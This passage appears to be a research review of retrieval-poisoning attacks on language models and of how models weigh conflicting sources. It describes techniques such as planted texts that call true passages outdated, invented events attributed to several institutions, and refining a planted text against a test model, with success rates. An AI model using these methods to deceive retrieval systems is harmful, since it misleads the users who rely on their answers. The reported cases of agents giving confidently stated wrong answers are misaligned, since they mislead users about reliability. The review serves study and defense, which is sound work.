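When several passages contradicted a plain assertion, GPT-4o-mini usually did not adopt it, so the amount of evidence on each side did affect its answers. But when the one dissenting text called the others outdated, the model followed it about three quarters of the time. The researchers do not report how many of the added texts reached the model, so the exact balance of evidence is unknown. Still, this is the clearest sign of bad judgment in these experiments, because a single unsupported text overrode passages that agreed with one another merely by calling them outdated.

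### When true texts crowd out false ones

In the later benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea with five planted texts per question and medium and large additions. They again used GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved passages. The additions also pushed planted texts out of the search results. The share of retrieved passages that were still planted texts helps to separate this effect from the reader model's judgment.

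| Attack and Natural Questions corpus | Places held by planted texts | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, original | 96% | 62% | 27% |
| PoisonedRAG, medium addition | 48% | 11% | 65% |
| PoisonedRAG, large addition | 19% | 3% | 89% |
| CorruptRAG rewritten, original | 95% | 88% | 4% |
| CorruptRAG rewritten, medium addition | 40% | 50% | 36% |
| CorruptRAG rewritten, large addition | 17% | 20% | 74% |

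In the first row, planted texts filled the context as completely as in the original PoisonedRAG test, but the attack succeeded 62% of the time instead of 97%. GPT-4o-mini still answered 27% of the questions correctly, so even near-unanimous false evidence does not guarantee a false answer. The benchmark used different questions as well as a different model, so the change of model does not explain all of the difference in success rates.

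In the second row, an average of 2.4 of the five passages were planted, and PoisonedRAG succeeded on 11% of the questions. In the original experiment with PaLM 2, two or three planted texts among five had succeeded on 76% to 84%. Much of this gap is probably due to a shortage of correct evidence in the original experiment. Most queries in the unexpanded corpus retrieve only one text with the correct answer, whereas in the expanded corpus the planted texts competed with several.

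CorruptRAG's rewritten version held slightly fewer places among the retrieved passages on the medium corpus but succeeded on 50% of the questions, which again suggests that success depended on the content of the texts rather than their number. The template version succeeded on only 14% because it held just 7% of the places there. It had done well in the original paper, where ten retrieved passages left more room for it.

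An operator could therefore protect a corpus by adding true texts on each subject an attacker might target. This works for well-documented facts, but few true texts exist on a question such as whether Larkfield recalled its child seat, and the operator would have to foresee the lie to write them.

### An invented change of knowledge

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the limit of one text per question, but adds an explanation to CorruptRAG's claim that the accepted answer is out of date. The planted text presents that answer as formerly correct, describes invented events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to several institutions. Before planting the text, the attacker tests it on another language model and revises it if the model doesn't accept it.

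A document that lists several institutions is still only one source, so a reader that counted each institution as independent evidence would make the same mistake as one that counted copies of a document as separate sources.

The researchers tested five attacks, each with one planted text per question, on four small open models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. AuthChain, another single-text attack, supports the false answer with fabricated evidence and an appeal to authority. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the four models.

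| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The corpora were far smaller than in the earlier experiments. Lu and colleagues indexed only the passages that the makers of each question set had linked to the 100 targeted questions: 115 to 127 for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO. They then added 100 planted texts, one for each question. On Natural Questions, almost half of the five retrieved passages were planted, but at most one of them concerned the question being asked. The model typically received one false text, about one true passage and three irrelevant ones, so the false text competed with about one relevant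 passage rather than four, as in the PoisonedRAG test with one planted text.

On MS-MARCO, which had the largest corpus, the retriever returned one of ToxicRAG's planted texts for only 66% of the questions, but the attack succeeded on 61% to 63% of all questions. If a model gave the chosen false answer only when it had received a planted text, ToxicRAG succeeded at least 92% of the time when its texts reached the model. The same calculation gives a minimum of 70% to 75% for the rewritten CorruptRAG and 39% to 49% for PoisonedRAG. ToxicRAG's texts appear to have been the least likely to be retrieved on MS-MARCO, but the most persuasive once retrieved.

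The table's ranking of the attacks is uncertain. With Llama-3-8B and the same nominal settings, ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of the Natural Questions queries in the main experiment but 71% in a comparison of retrievers. That 17-point gap is larger than any of its leads over the strongest rival, which ranged from 0 to 11 points, though the two runs may have used different questions. Still, one planted text is often enough, as ToxicRAG's success rate with a single text ranged from 54% to 79% across four retrievers and the three question sets.

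The experiments also don't show which part of the story persuaded the models. Varying the number of requested institutions from 5 to 25 made little difference to the success rate, but the researchers did not test the institutions and the invented events separately. The results therefore don't establish that a claim of wide agreement made the models believe the text.

### Other systems and newer models

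More elaborate systems offer some protection, mostly by keeping planted texts from reaching the model that writes the answer. Zou and colleagues' black-box attack succeeded on 77% of Natural Questions queries against Self-RAG, in which the model learns to decide when it needs retrieved passages and to criticise its own answers. The rate was 78% against Corrective RAG, which uses an evaluator to score the relevance of retrieved passages. An agent that searched step by step gave the attacker's answer on 72% of queries from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO.

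Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks on six advanced designs in their benchmark and found that many were vulnerable. The attacks were less effective in two cases, neither of which required the model to recognise a false passage. FLARE, which skips retrieval when the model does not seem to need it, resisted them strongly. The attacks also did worse in multi-turn conversations, where the system rewrites each question using the earlier turns, so the planted texts match it less closely.

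The benchmark also compared ten reader models from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in early 2025. All ten were substantially vulnerable on Natural Questions. Claude was much more resistant than the others, especially to attacks designed to produce a particular false answer. The models faced the same attacks on the same corpus, so susceptibility depends on the reader model as well as on the search results.

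PoisonedRAG tested models from 2023, CorruptRAG tested OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, and ToxicRAG tested models with at most eight billion parameters. None of the four papers tests a frontier model released in 2026. Recent models differed widely in the track-record experiment by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, so attack success rates on older models are a poor guide to how vulnerable any one recent model is.

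## What models go by when sources conflict

Web pages often contradict one another even when nobody is trying to deceive a language model. For example, a search on whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer returns some pages that report a link and others that dismiss it. A model asked for a yes or no answer has to favour one side, and its choice shows how it weighs evidence.

### Relevance and style

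Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested which features of a page influence a model's choice between conflicting sources. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions on subjects from oncology to web design, then searched Google for pages on both sides. From each page they took the passage closest to the question, 365 words long on average. Two language models labelled the answer each passage supported, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed. For Llama 2 Chat, one of the five models they tested, this left 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

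The researchers gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and told it to use only those texts. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. For a question q and a paragraph p that supports "yes", the definition is

WR(p, q) = average over p′ of 1[ f(p, p′, q) = yes ]

Here p′ ranges over the paragraphs that support "no", f is the model's answer, and 1[…] counts the contests in which that answer is "yes". The order of the paragraphs can affect a model's answer, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders. They also left out paragraphs with fewer than five opponents.

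In four of the five models, paragraphs whose embeddings were closer to the question's won more often. GPT-4 was the exception, but its result is based on only 38 paragraphs. Readability and vocabulary size were unrelated to win rate in any model.

A correlation can't show what caused the wins, so the researchers also edited the paragraphs that supported "yes" and measured the change. Four of the edits made a paragraph more relevant to the question:

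- opening it with "The following text is about the question:" and then the question itself
- adding sentences that contained the question's keywords
- rewriting the whole text around the question
- adding one sentence that made the answer obvious

Another six edits changed the text's style or supporting detail. They added scientific references, background information or a fictitious author's name and phone number, or they made the text more confident, technical or objective. As a control, the researchers added only "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

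Compared with the control, the relevance edits raised win rates substantially, while the style edits mostly made no difference or lowered them.

The result for the opening line is the clearest sign of poor judgment, because the line contains no information about the answer and so should not have influenced the models. The sentence that made the answer obvious is a less clean test, because it also added an assertion, and a reader may reasonably respond to a plainer statement.

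Retrievers also favour pages that repeat the question's words, so such a page can have an advantage both in the ranking and when the model reads it. The rival's page about Larkfield would have both advantages, and the texts planted in the PoisonedRAG experiments may have had them too.

The models are harder to fault for ignoring references and a neutral tone. The researchers had Claude Instant add the references without changing a text's content, so they added no new findings, and Claude may have invented them. References support a claim if true pages include them more often than false ones, or if the reader can look them up, which the tested models could not do. A language model can also add references or an objective tone to any text in seconds, so these features are a weaker guide to truth than they were when they took effort. The false passages in the MIRAGE experiment were neutral in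 tone, and ToxicRAG's planted texts cited several institutions.

Wan and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments do not align with those of humans. But they did not test people on the same paragraphs, and relied instead on earlier studies of how people rate websites. People can also find a false page credible.

The questions have no agreed answers, so the win rate measures a paragraph's influence rather than the model's accuracy. Some of the conflicts are only apparent. One page places coral snakes in Africa and another in the southern United States because the pages concern different groups of snakes. Pages on whether the Florida panther is close to extinction disagree partly because they describe different times. The researchers did not supply the pages' dates or web addresses, which could have helped resolve some of these conflicts.

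### Who published the claim

In later experiments, researchers did tell models where a claim came from. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions together with a passage that contained the correct answer and cited either a reputable source or an anonymous online post. When asked, both models gave higher confidence figures with the reputable source, as Bayes' rule would suggest, but they answered more accurately with the anonymous post, so the extra confidence was misplaced. The researchers also estimated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, and by that measure the reputable source did not reliably raise it.

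This experiment cannot show whether a respectable label makes a model accept a falsehood, because every passage contained the correct answer. In another test, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 passages that belonged to other questions, which should have had no effect. Its stated confidence fell from 85% to 71% and its accuracy from 67% to 53%. Passages that contradicted the correct answer had a smaller effect, lowering confidence to 83% and accuracy to 57%.

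Schuster and colleagues tested conflicting claims directly in their experiment with 13 openly downloadable models. They measured a model's source preference by how much the probability of answer A changed once the sources' names appeared:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source to one marked "No source available". Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The ranking that best represented all the models put government first, newspapers second and individuals last. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers.

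This ranking is a sensible default, since a civil registry is more likely than a stranger online to have someone's date of birth right. But all the sources were fictitious, so the models were giving extra weight to nonexistent newspapers because of names like "The Herald". Someone writing a false page can choose such a name as easily as a neutral tone. The name is useful evidence only if the model can also tell whether the publisher is genuine.

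Repetition still overrode this ranking. Adding a second copy of a social media user's table under the same name shifted the models' preferences towards it by an average of 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when the copies were under two users' names, but only 6 when a single copy carried both names. Models also preferred a repeated table with no source to a single table with a named source.

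Further training can make a model less swayed by repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same answers whether or not a claim was repeated, using only newspapers and private individuals as sources. They then tested it on government agencies and social media users, with an instruction to consider credibility. After training, repetition shifted its preferences by 7 points instead of 33. The setting was narrow, though, because the model had to choose between two answers without reasoning step by step.

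A model can judge real publishers by what it learned about them in training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 mostly small models pairs of news stories with the same content, each labelled with a different outlet, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. A model that went only by the content would favour no outlet. Several models, especially the larger ones, strongly preferred some outlets to others, and these models largely agreed on the ranking. In a test with articles from a news aggregator, the outlet's name mattered more than the article's content. Telling the models to disregard the source had little effect.

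Some of these preferences reflected the publisher's expertise. When the researchers asked for seminar readings, the models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health but only 19% for computer vision. Other preferences were hard to justify, such as treating a source "established in" a given year differently from one described by the equivalent age. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle, apparently because it did not recognise the handle. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit such gaps by impersonating a trusted publisher.

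These results show that models detect and use a publisher's name, but not that they use it well, because judging a publisher's standards is different from deciding which of two conflicting claims is true. Models also don't reliably favour the sources they rate as more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, Schuster and colleagues found that a model rated one source as more credible when asked directly but favoured the other when the two conflicted. Wan and colleagues had earlier found little relation between the credibility scores models gave to paragraphs and the paragraphs' win rates.

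These studies used small or older models. Newer models differed widely in the track-record experiment by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, but that experiment gave them each source's past accuracy, which indicates reliability more directly than the source's name does.

### A page against the model's memory

A model can also check a claim against what it learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how six models handled documents that contradicted this knowledge. Each model answered more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, first from memory and then with a document that contained either the correct answer or an altered one. To alter the answers, the researchers multiplied numbers by between 0.1 and 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar, invented or comical ones.

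The table covers cases where either the model's memory or the document was right, but not both. In the remaining cases, the model gave a third answer.

| Model | False document: adopted it | False document: kept own correct answer | Correct document: adopted it | Correct document: kept own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
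| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |

The paper's main finding, that models override their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, holds only for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Claude Opus did so half as often.

Adopting a false value was sometimes reasonable. Most reference documents are right, and the models had no indication that someone had altered these. With correct documents, GPT-4o's accuracy doubled from 47% to 94%, so deferring to them usually helped. The standard prompt also included an instruction to use the retrieved text. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to use its own judgment as well, it followed the documents less often. Some of the credulity in a deployed system may therefore come from the developer's instructions.

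Still, better judgment seems possible. Claude Opus and GPT-4o both accepted about 90% of the true corrections, but Opus adopted far fewer of the false values.

The models followed the document less often when they were more confident in their original answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability a model gave to that answer, which they could obtain for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the rate at which the model followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. By comparison, a reader who thought an answer 90% likely to be right would need much stronger evidence to abandon it than one who thought it 50% likely, because the odds that it is right are nine times as high.

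The models also adopted a document's value less often the further it was from their own answer. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It adopted 45 mg from an altered document, but when the document gave 300 mg, it still answered 20 mg. The models would therefore probably catch absurd errors more often than plausible ones, which honest authors are also more likely to overlook.

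Adding other documents on the topic helped GPT-4o more than Claude Opus. When the researchers added four similar documents, the rate at which GPT-4o adopted false values fell from 58% to 38%, while the rate at which it accepted true corrections fell only from 90% to 87%. For Claude Opus, the first rate fell from 29% to 24% and the second from 90% to 78%.

### The cost of resisting falsehoods

A model that ignored these documents would avoid every false value in them but would also miss every correction. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that a test must include cases where the document is right and the model is wrong. The attack success rate used in poisoning experiments does not measure whether a model accepts corrections, so a system that ignores its corpus would get 0%, the best possible score.

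The researchers then tried to make models more resistant by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to its answer from memory and its answer from the document, and keeping the answer with the higher probability. Models tend to assign very high probabilities to answers they have just read, so an adjusted version compares percentiles instead, ranking each probability among those of all the model's answers of the same kind (from memory or from a document).

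The table shows the effect of the adjusted version. The paper appears to report each error as a share of all conflicts. Because half the conflicts were of each kind, the two error rates in the table are double the published ones.

| Model | Adopted a false value: before, after | Kept a wrong answer despite a true correction: before, after | Overall accuracy: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61%, 21% | 4%, 17% | 62%, 75% |
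| GPT-3.5 | 63%, 22% | 6%, 29% | 54%, 70% |
| Llama 3 | 53%, 22% | 4%, 38% | 50%, 65% |

All three models adopted far fewer false values but rejected many more true corrections. Overall accuracy rose because false documents were as common as true ones in this comparison, which would rarely be the case in a search system's results.

The effect in ordinary use depends on how often the document is the one in error. Call this share of conflicts f. For GPT-4o, the method prevents about 0.39 errors per conflict in which the document is wrong and adds about 0.13 per conflict in which the document is right. It therefore helps only if

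0.39 × f > 0.13 × (1 − f)

which means that the document must be wrong in more than about a quarter of the conflicts.

That share depends on both the documents and the model's knowledge. If a fraction e of documents are wrong, the model's memory is right on a fraction m of questions, and the two kinds of error are independent, then

f = e × m / [ e × m + (1 − e) × (1 − m) ]

If 5% of documents were wrong, the document would be wrong in only about 4% of its conflicts with GPT-4o's memory, because GPT-4o knew 47% of the ClashEval answers from memory. It should then nearly always defer to the document. If its memory were right 95% of the time, the same documents would be wrong in half of the conflicts, and resisting them more often would help. These figures are only illustrative, because the method's error rates would also change with the questions.

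No single rule for how much to trust retrieved text will therefore work well on every question. GPT-4o's memory was right on only 9% of the news questions, so there was little reason to favour it over the retrieved text, though there would be good reason to do so on a settled and famous fact. A model needs to recognise which kind of question it faces, and its confidence is a partial guide. A method that used GPT-4o's confidence to decide when to restore its original answers reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for one that restored them at random, when both rejected corrections at the same rate.

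### Misleading posts and conflicting search results

Wu and colleagues wrote the errors into their documents, but misleading text also occurs naturally. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGuard, a test built from 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. Its evidence consists of 16,331 Reddit posts. Models had to judge each claim true or false, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

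The researchers labelled a post misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict when given it, supporting if the verdict was right, and unrelated if GPT-4 rated the post irrelevant. About 11% of the posts were misleading, 16% supporting and the rest unrelated. The table shows the accuracy of five of the eight models they tested.

| Model | No posts | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | Misleading posts only |
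|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

The last column exaggerates the problem because the researchers chose those posts for having misled a language model. Still, models other than GPT-4 also have this weakness. GPT-4o lost the least accuracy of the five models, which included models from other developers.

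The middle columns are closer to normal use. All eight models did worse with retrieved posts than without any, although o4-mini's loss was small enough to be due to chance. Reddit is a poor source for checking political claims, and a system with better documents might well have gained from retrieval. But the prompt warned the models that the text might be unrelated or wrong. A careful reader with only weak evidence would have kept to what they already knew, so the losses suggest poor judgment even without an attack.

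The misleading posts seldom contained outright falsehoods. In one example, a post expressed doubt about a claim without contradicting it, and the model treated the opinion as a fact. In another, the post described a different period from the claim. Both posts were on topic but proved little about the claim, like the opening line that Wan and colleagues added to their paragraphs. This may explain why Corrective RAG, which filters documents by relevance, did not help. Llama 2 scored 37% when it used Corrective RAG with posts collected for the claims, and 51% when it had no posts.

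Zeng and colleagues also gave 64 claims to four people. The two without special knowledge of politics became more accurate when they read the posts, while the two experts were about as accurate with the posts as without them. These results differ from the models', but four people are too few to establish a difference.

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the live web instead of a fixed collection. Each of its 254 questions has one verifiable answer, but a Google search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. The results for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, show the trade-off between memory and retrieved text. When the researchers pasted search results into its prompt, its overall accuracy fell from 22.4% to 11.0%, and the drop came from questions that its training could have covered.

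| Questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answer never changes | 32.9% | 15.2% |
| Answer changes over several years | 24.3% | 9.9% |
| Answer changes within a year | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| Answer dates from before 2024 | 35.6% | 14.8% |
| Answer dates from 2025 | 0.0% | 5.4% |

The search results displaced correct answers about older and more stable facts. For recent facts, DeepSeek R1 had almost no correct answers to displace, and its accuracy rose slightly.

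Models that had learned to run searches themselves did better. With ChatGPT's built-in search, GPT-5, released in August 2025, rose from 37.8% to 63.8% on the same questions, and its smaller version from 16.9% to 60.2%. Pham and colleagues caution that they tested both models after publishing the questions, so the models may have found the answers online. Still, conflicting search results do not always make a model worse. GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points with the built-in search but lost slightly when the researchers pasted the results into its prompt, so how a system searches matters as well as the model.

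On a harder set of 111 questions, GPT-5 scored 43.2%. Some older models' low scores on it mean little, because the researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and three other models failed on every attempt. Pham and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning can get a model caught up in misleading results. The evidence for this is weak, because o4-mini's drop from 6.3% to 4.5% with more reasoning is a difference of two questions.

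Some of the errors have causes other than trusting the wrong page. When given only pages that supported the correct answer, GPT-4.1 still answered 48% of the 254 questions correctly and DeepSeek R1 49%. Many of the questions require counting, comparing similar events or reading a chart, and a model can fail at these even with reliable sources. People found the questions hard too. Five researchers with unlimited use of Google and up to 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50, compared with 28% for o3, the best model in that comparison. When they received five pages for each question, one correct and four conflicting or misleading, their average rose to 50.4%.

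## One false article at the top of a synthetic web

Nobody controlled what Google returned for SealQA's questions, so its results can't show how much harm any single page did. To control the search results, Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, invented a small web with its own sites, events and search engine. They put one false article at the top of the results of an agent's first search. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though it had unlimited searches and the true articles were still available.

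### How the researchers built the web

Researchers who build a synthetic web know which claims are true, control which page ranks first, and can ask about events that appear in no training data. On the real web, nobody has labelled every page as true or false, pages and rankings change from day to day, and a model may answer from its training instead of from the pages it finds.

The researchers built four separate worlds with 77 sites in total. About 40% of the sites were blogs and 30% were news sites, and the rest included research and conspiracy sites. The researchers gave each site a credibility score, which was between 0.1 and 0.4 for 43% of the sites and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the others. They left out the middle of the scale because models in pilot tests had trouble telling sites in that range from more and less credible ones. A site's score did not affect how often it published, so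 an agent couldn't find the reliable sites by counting articles.

A language model helped invent the topics. The worlds contained thousands of articles, averaging about 600 words. The articles on each topic included factual timelines, pieces written from a particular point of view, and plausible falsehoods with invented figures, studies and quotations. So the web the agents searched already contained plenty of misinformation, although Shah and Ozgur describe the planted article as a single falsehood among thousands of truthful sources.

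The researchers drew 587 questions from the facts of these worlds. Some required a single fact, and others a comparison, a timeline or an evaluation. They removed every question that a strong model could answer without tools, so that the answers had to come from the articles.

An agent had tools for searching and for opening articles. Searches matched articles to the question by keywords and meaning, and returned each article's title, domain and a short extract. The agent then gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence level from 0 to 100%, and another language model graded the answer.

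In the standard condition, the search engine worked normally. In the adversarial condition, the researchers added an article at the top of the results of the agent's first search. They wrote it on the question's topic and included detailed claims that contradicted the correct answer. Six models attempted each question ten times in each condition, for a total of 70,440 runs.

### What one article did

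The table gives accuracy in both conditions and the average number of tool calls per question, counting both searches and opened articles.

| Model | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: false article first | Correct answers lost | Tool calls: standard | Tool calls: false article first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
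| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | – | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows don't measure credulity. In the standard condition, o4-mini used a tool about once in every 50 questions, and the planted article reaches a model only if it searches. The evidence therefore comes from four models, all made by OpenAI.

For those four, the effect is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5 was the best at finding answers but not the hardest to mislead. It lost the most percentage points, while o3 kept the largest share of its correct answers.

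These figures measure accuracy, not attack success rates. Shah and Ozgur gave the grader both the correct answers and the planted claims, but they don't report how many wrong answers repeated the planted claim. Some clearly didn't repeat it. For example, on a question about pricing computing power by its carbon emissions, one agent made ten tool calls and replied that its data were incomplete, although several articles contained what it needed.

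In another case, the agent plainly did believe the article. The multi-part question was about standards for edge computing, which means processing data close to the devices that produce it. The planted article described standards that did not exist. GPT-4o made six tool calls, more than five times its average, and then cited the invented standards with high confidence. It gave no sign of noticing that nothing else corroborated them. The true articles were still in the index, and a suspicious reader could have searched for a standard by name to see whether any other site mentioned it.

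### Searching and confidence

Shah and Ozgur conclude that agents rarely search further when the evidence conflicts. The averages in the table show that the false article barely changed how much the agents searched, but an agent may not have seen any conflict. GPT-4o averaged little more than one tool call, so it typically ran a single search and answered from the extracts without opening any article. If the true articles' extracts didn't mention the disputed fact, GPT-4o had no conflict to notice. Its mistake was stopping after one source, which it also did in the standard condition.

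This explanation works less well for GPT-5, which made five or more calls on 62% of the questions in the adversarial condition, so it must often have seen other articles on the topic. More searching did not guarantee a correct answer. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 tool calls to build a timeline of new regulations and still put the events in the wrong order.

Counting calls is a crude way to measure whether an agent knows that it needs more evidence. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, examined the steps of each search instead. They scored the evidence an agent had at each turn t by adding two marks of 0 or 1:

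E(t) = clarity(t) + sufficiency(t)

Evidence is clear if it is unambiguous, and sufficient if it is enough to answer the question. An ideal agent answers only when E = 2. An agent that often answers at E = 0 is overconfident, and one that often declines to answer at E = 2 is too cautious. In 28,493 runs, agents trained to search by reinforcement learning gathered evidence well but reasoned from it poorly, which is consistent with GPT-5's 162 calls.

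However, neither mark depends on whether the evidence is true or a second source agrees. The planted article is clear and fully answers the question, so an agent that read it and answered at once would have E = 2 and count as well calibrated.

The agents' stated confidence is better evidence of poor judgment. Shah and Ozgur plot the averages without listing them, but they do publish each model's expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps in proportion to the number of answers. The overall gap between confidence and accuracy cannot be larger than this error, so

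average confidence ≤ accuracy + calibration error

The two sides are equal if a model is overconfident in every band, which is likely for models that were wrong this often. On that assumption, the published figures give the following estimates.

| Model | Average confidence: standard | Average confidence: false article first | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 82% | −47 points |
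| o3 | 68% | 65% | −32 points |
| o1 | 73% | 73% | −31 points |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 76% | −23 points |

Three of the models reported about the same confidence as before. GPT-5's stated confidence seems to have fallen somewhat, so it may have detected some of the conflict, but it was still about 82% for answers that were right 18% of the time. An agent that found two incompatible accounts could have reported the conflict and given a low figure, even if it couldn't tell which account was false.

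### Was it a failure of source criticism?

Shah and Ozgur present the collapse as a failure to evaluate sources and combine evidence. The difficulty of the questions alone doesn't explain it. GPT-5 got a third of them wrong in the standard condition, but its accuracy fell by a further 47 points when the false article was planted. So in at least 47% of the paired runs, it found the right answer without the planted article and failed to find it with the article present, even though the same true articles were in the index both times.

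The invented sites are a more serious problem for this reading, because they made much source criticism impossible. A person who sees a surprising claim on an unfamiliar blog can check whether the BBC or a government agency has reported it. None of the 77 sites had a history outside the experiment, so no model could have learned which of them to trust. The agents could judge only by the domain name, the writing and the other articles, and the planted article had no obvious flaws of style.

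But people who took the same test were also unfamiliar with the sites, and they answered 98% of the questions correctly in the standard condition and 93% with the false article. They lost about one correct answer in 20, while GPT-5 lost nearly three in four. This suggests that comparing the articles was enough to find most of the answers. The researchers used only a small random sample of questions from one world, so the exact figures are uncertain, but sampling error could hardly explain a gap this large.

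There is also some evidence that information about sources would not have helped the models. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models documents of very different quality, including fan fiction and unsigned manifestos, along with details of where each came from. Even leading models of the time fell for the worst sources. The result also held for a collection of real news articles.

The test excludes questions that a model could answer from memory, so it measures what happens when an agent has no relevant knowledge of its own, as with the recall of an obscure car seat. The earlier ClashEval experiment found that models resisted false documents more when they were confident of their own answer. GPT-5 would presumably have done better on familiar subjects, so its 18.2% accuracy doesn't apply to every topic where a false page ranks first.

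### The first place or the best match?

Shah and Ozgur suggest that the models anchor on the first result and treat its rank as a sign of reliability. They link this to earlier findings that language models pay most attention to the beginning and end of a long text. Some trust in rank would be sensible on the real web, where search engines consider a site's reputation. In the synthetic web, the normal ranking reflected only how well an article matched the query, so a high rank was not evidence that an article was true.

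The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because the false article was always first. Unlike the other articles, it was also written specifically for the question. Three quarters of the questions asked for a comparison, a timeline or an evaluation. For many of these, an agent probably had to piece the true answer together from several articles, while the false article may have answered the question directly. Wan and colleagues found that models prefer the paragraph that addresses the question most directly, even when they see only two paragraphs and each comes first equally often. This preference could explain part of the collapse.

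Moving the same false article to fifth place would help separate the two explanations. If it did little harm there, the main weakness would be the attacker's control of the ranking, which would support the robustness diagnosis. If it did nearly as much harm, the main problem would be how the agents judge what they read. Putting a true article written for the question in first place would show how much the agents gain from the same habits when nobody is deceiving them.

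An honest mistake on the top-ranked page could also mislead an agent, because the agent cannot see why the page ranks first. But honest authors rarely invent studies and statistics to support their mistakes, and the experiment does not show how often an error without such support would mislead agents.

Another limit is that GPT-5, the newest of the six models, is over a year old. Later models may judge sources better, as GPT-6 Sol's result in the track-record experiment by Zhang, Jiang and Lu suggests. Shah and Ozgur also gave every model the same simple set-up, without the separate checking models that a commercial system might include.

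### A search tool that returns bad documents on demand

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) varied the quality of everything an agent found instead of adding a single article. Each time the agent searched, Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, wrote one new document of about 100 words. The researchers set separate chances that the document would be true, be relevant to the query, and come from a source that looked trustworthy. They tested each chance at 0%, 50% and 100% while keeping the other two at 100%.

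The test covered 12 systems and 400 questions, half from HotpotQA and half from BrowseComp-Plus. The BrowseComp-Plus questions require long searches, and the models could almost never answer them from memory. An agent could search up to 100 times. Six of the systems were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, small versions of GPT-5, each run at three levels of reasoning effort. The others were open models with three to eight billion parameters. Although the test is newer than the synthetic web, it did not use stronger models.

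The table shows what happened to five of the systems as the share of false documents rose. In the runs missing from the table, the agent said it didn't know, used up its searches or failed to answer in the required form.

| System | Correct: all true | Correct: half false | Correct: all false | Wrong: all true | Wrong: half false | Wrong: all false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 81.0% | 68.2% | 30.5% | 12.0% | 17.5% | 32.8% |
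| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63.2% | 40.8% | 24.2% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 8.2% |
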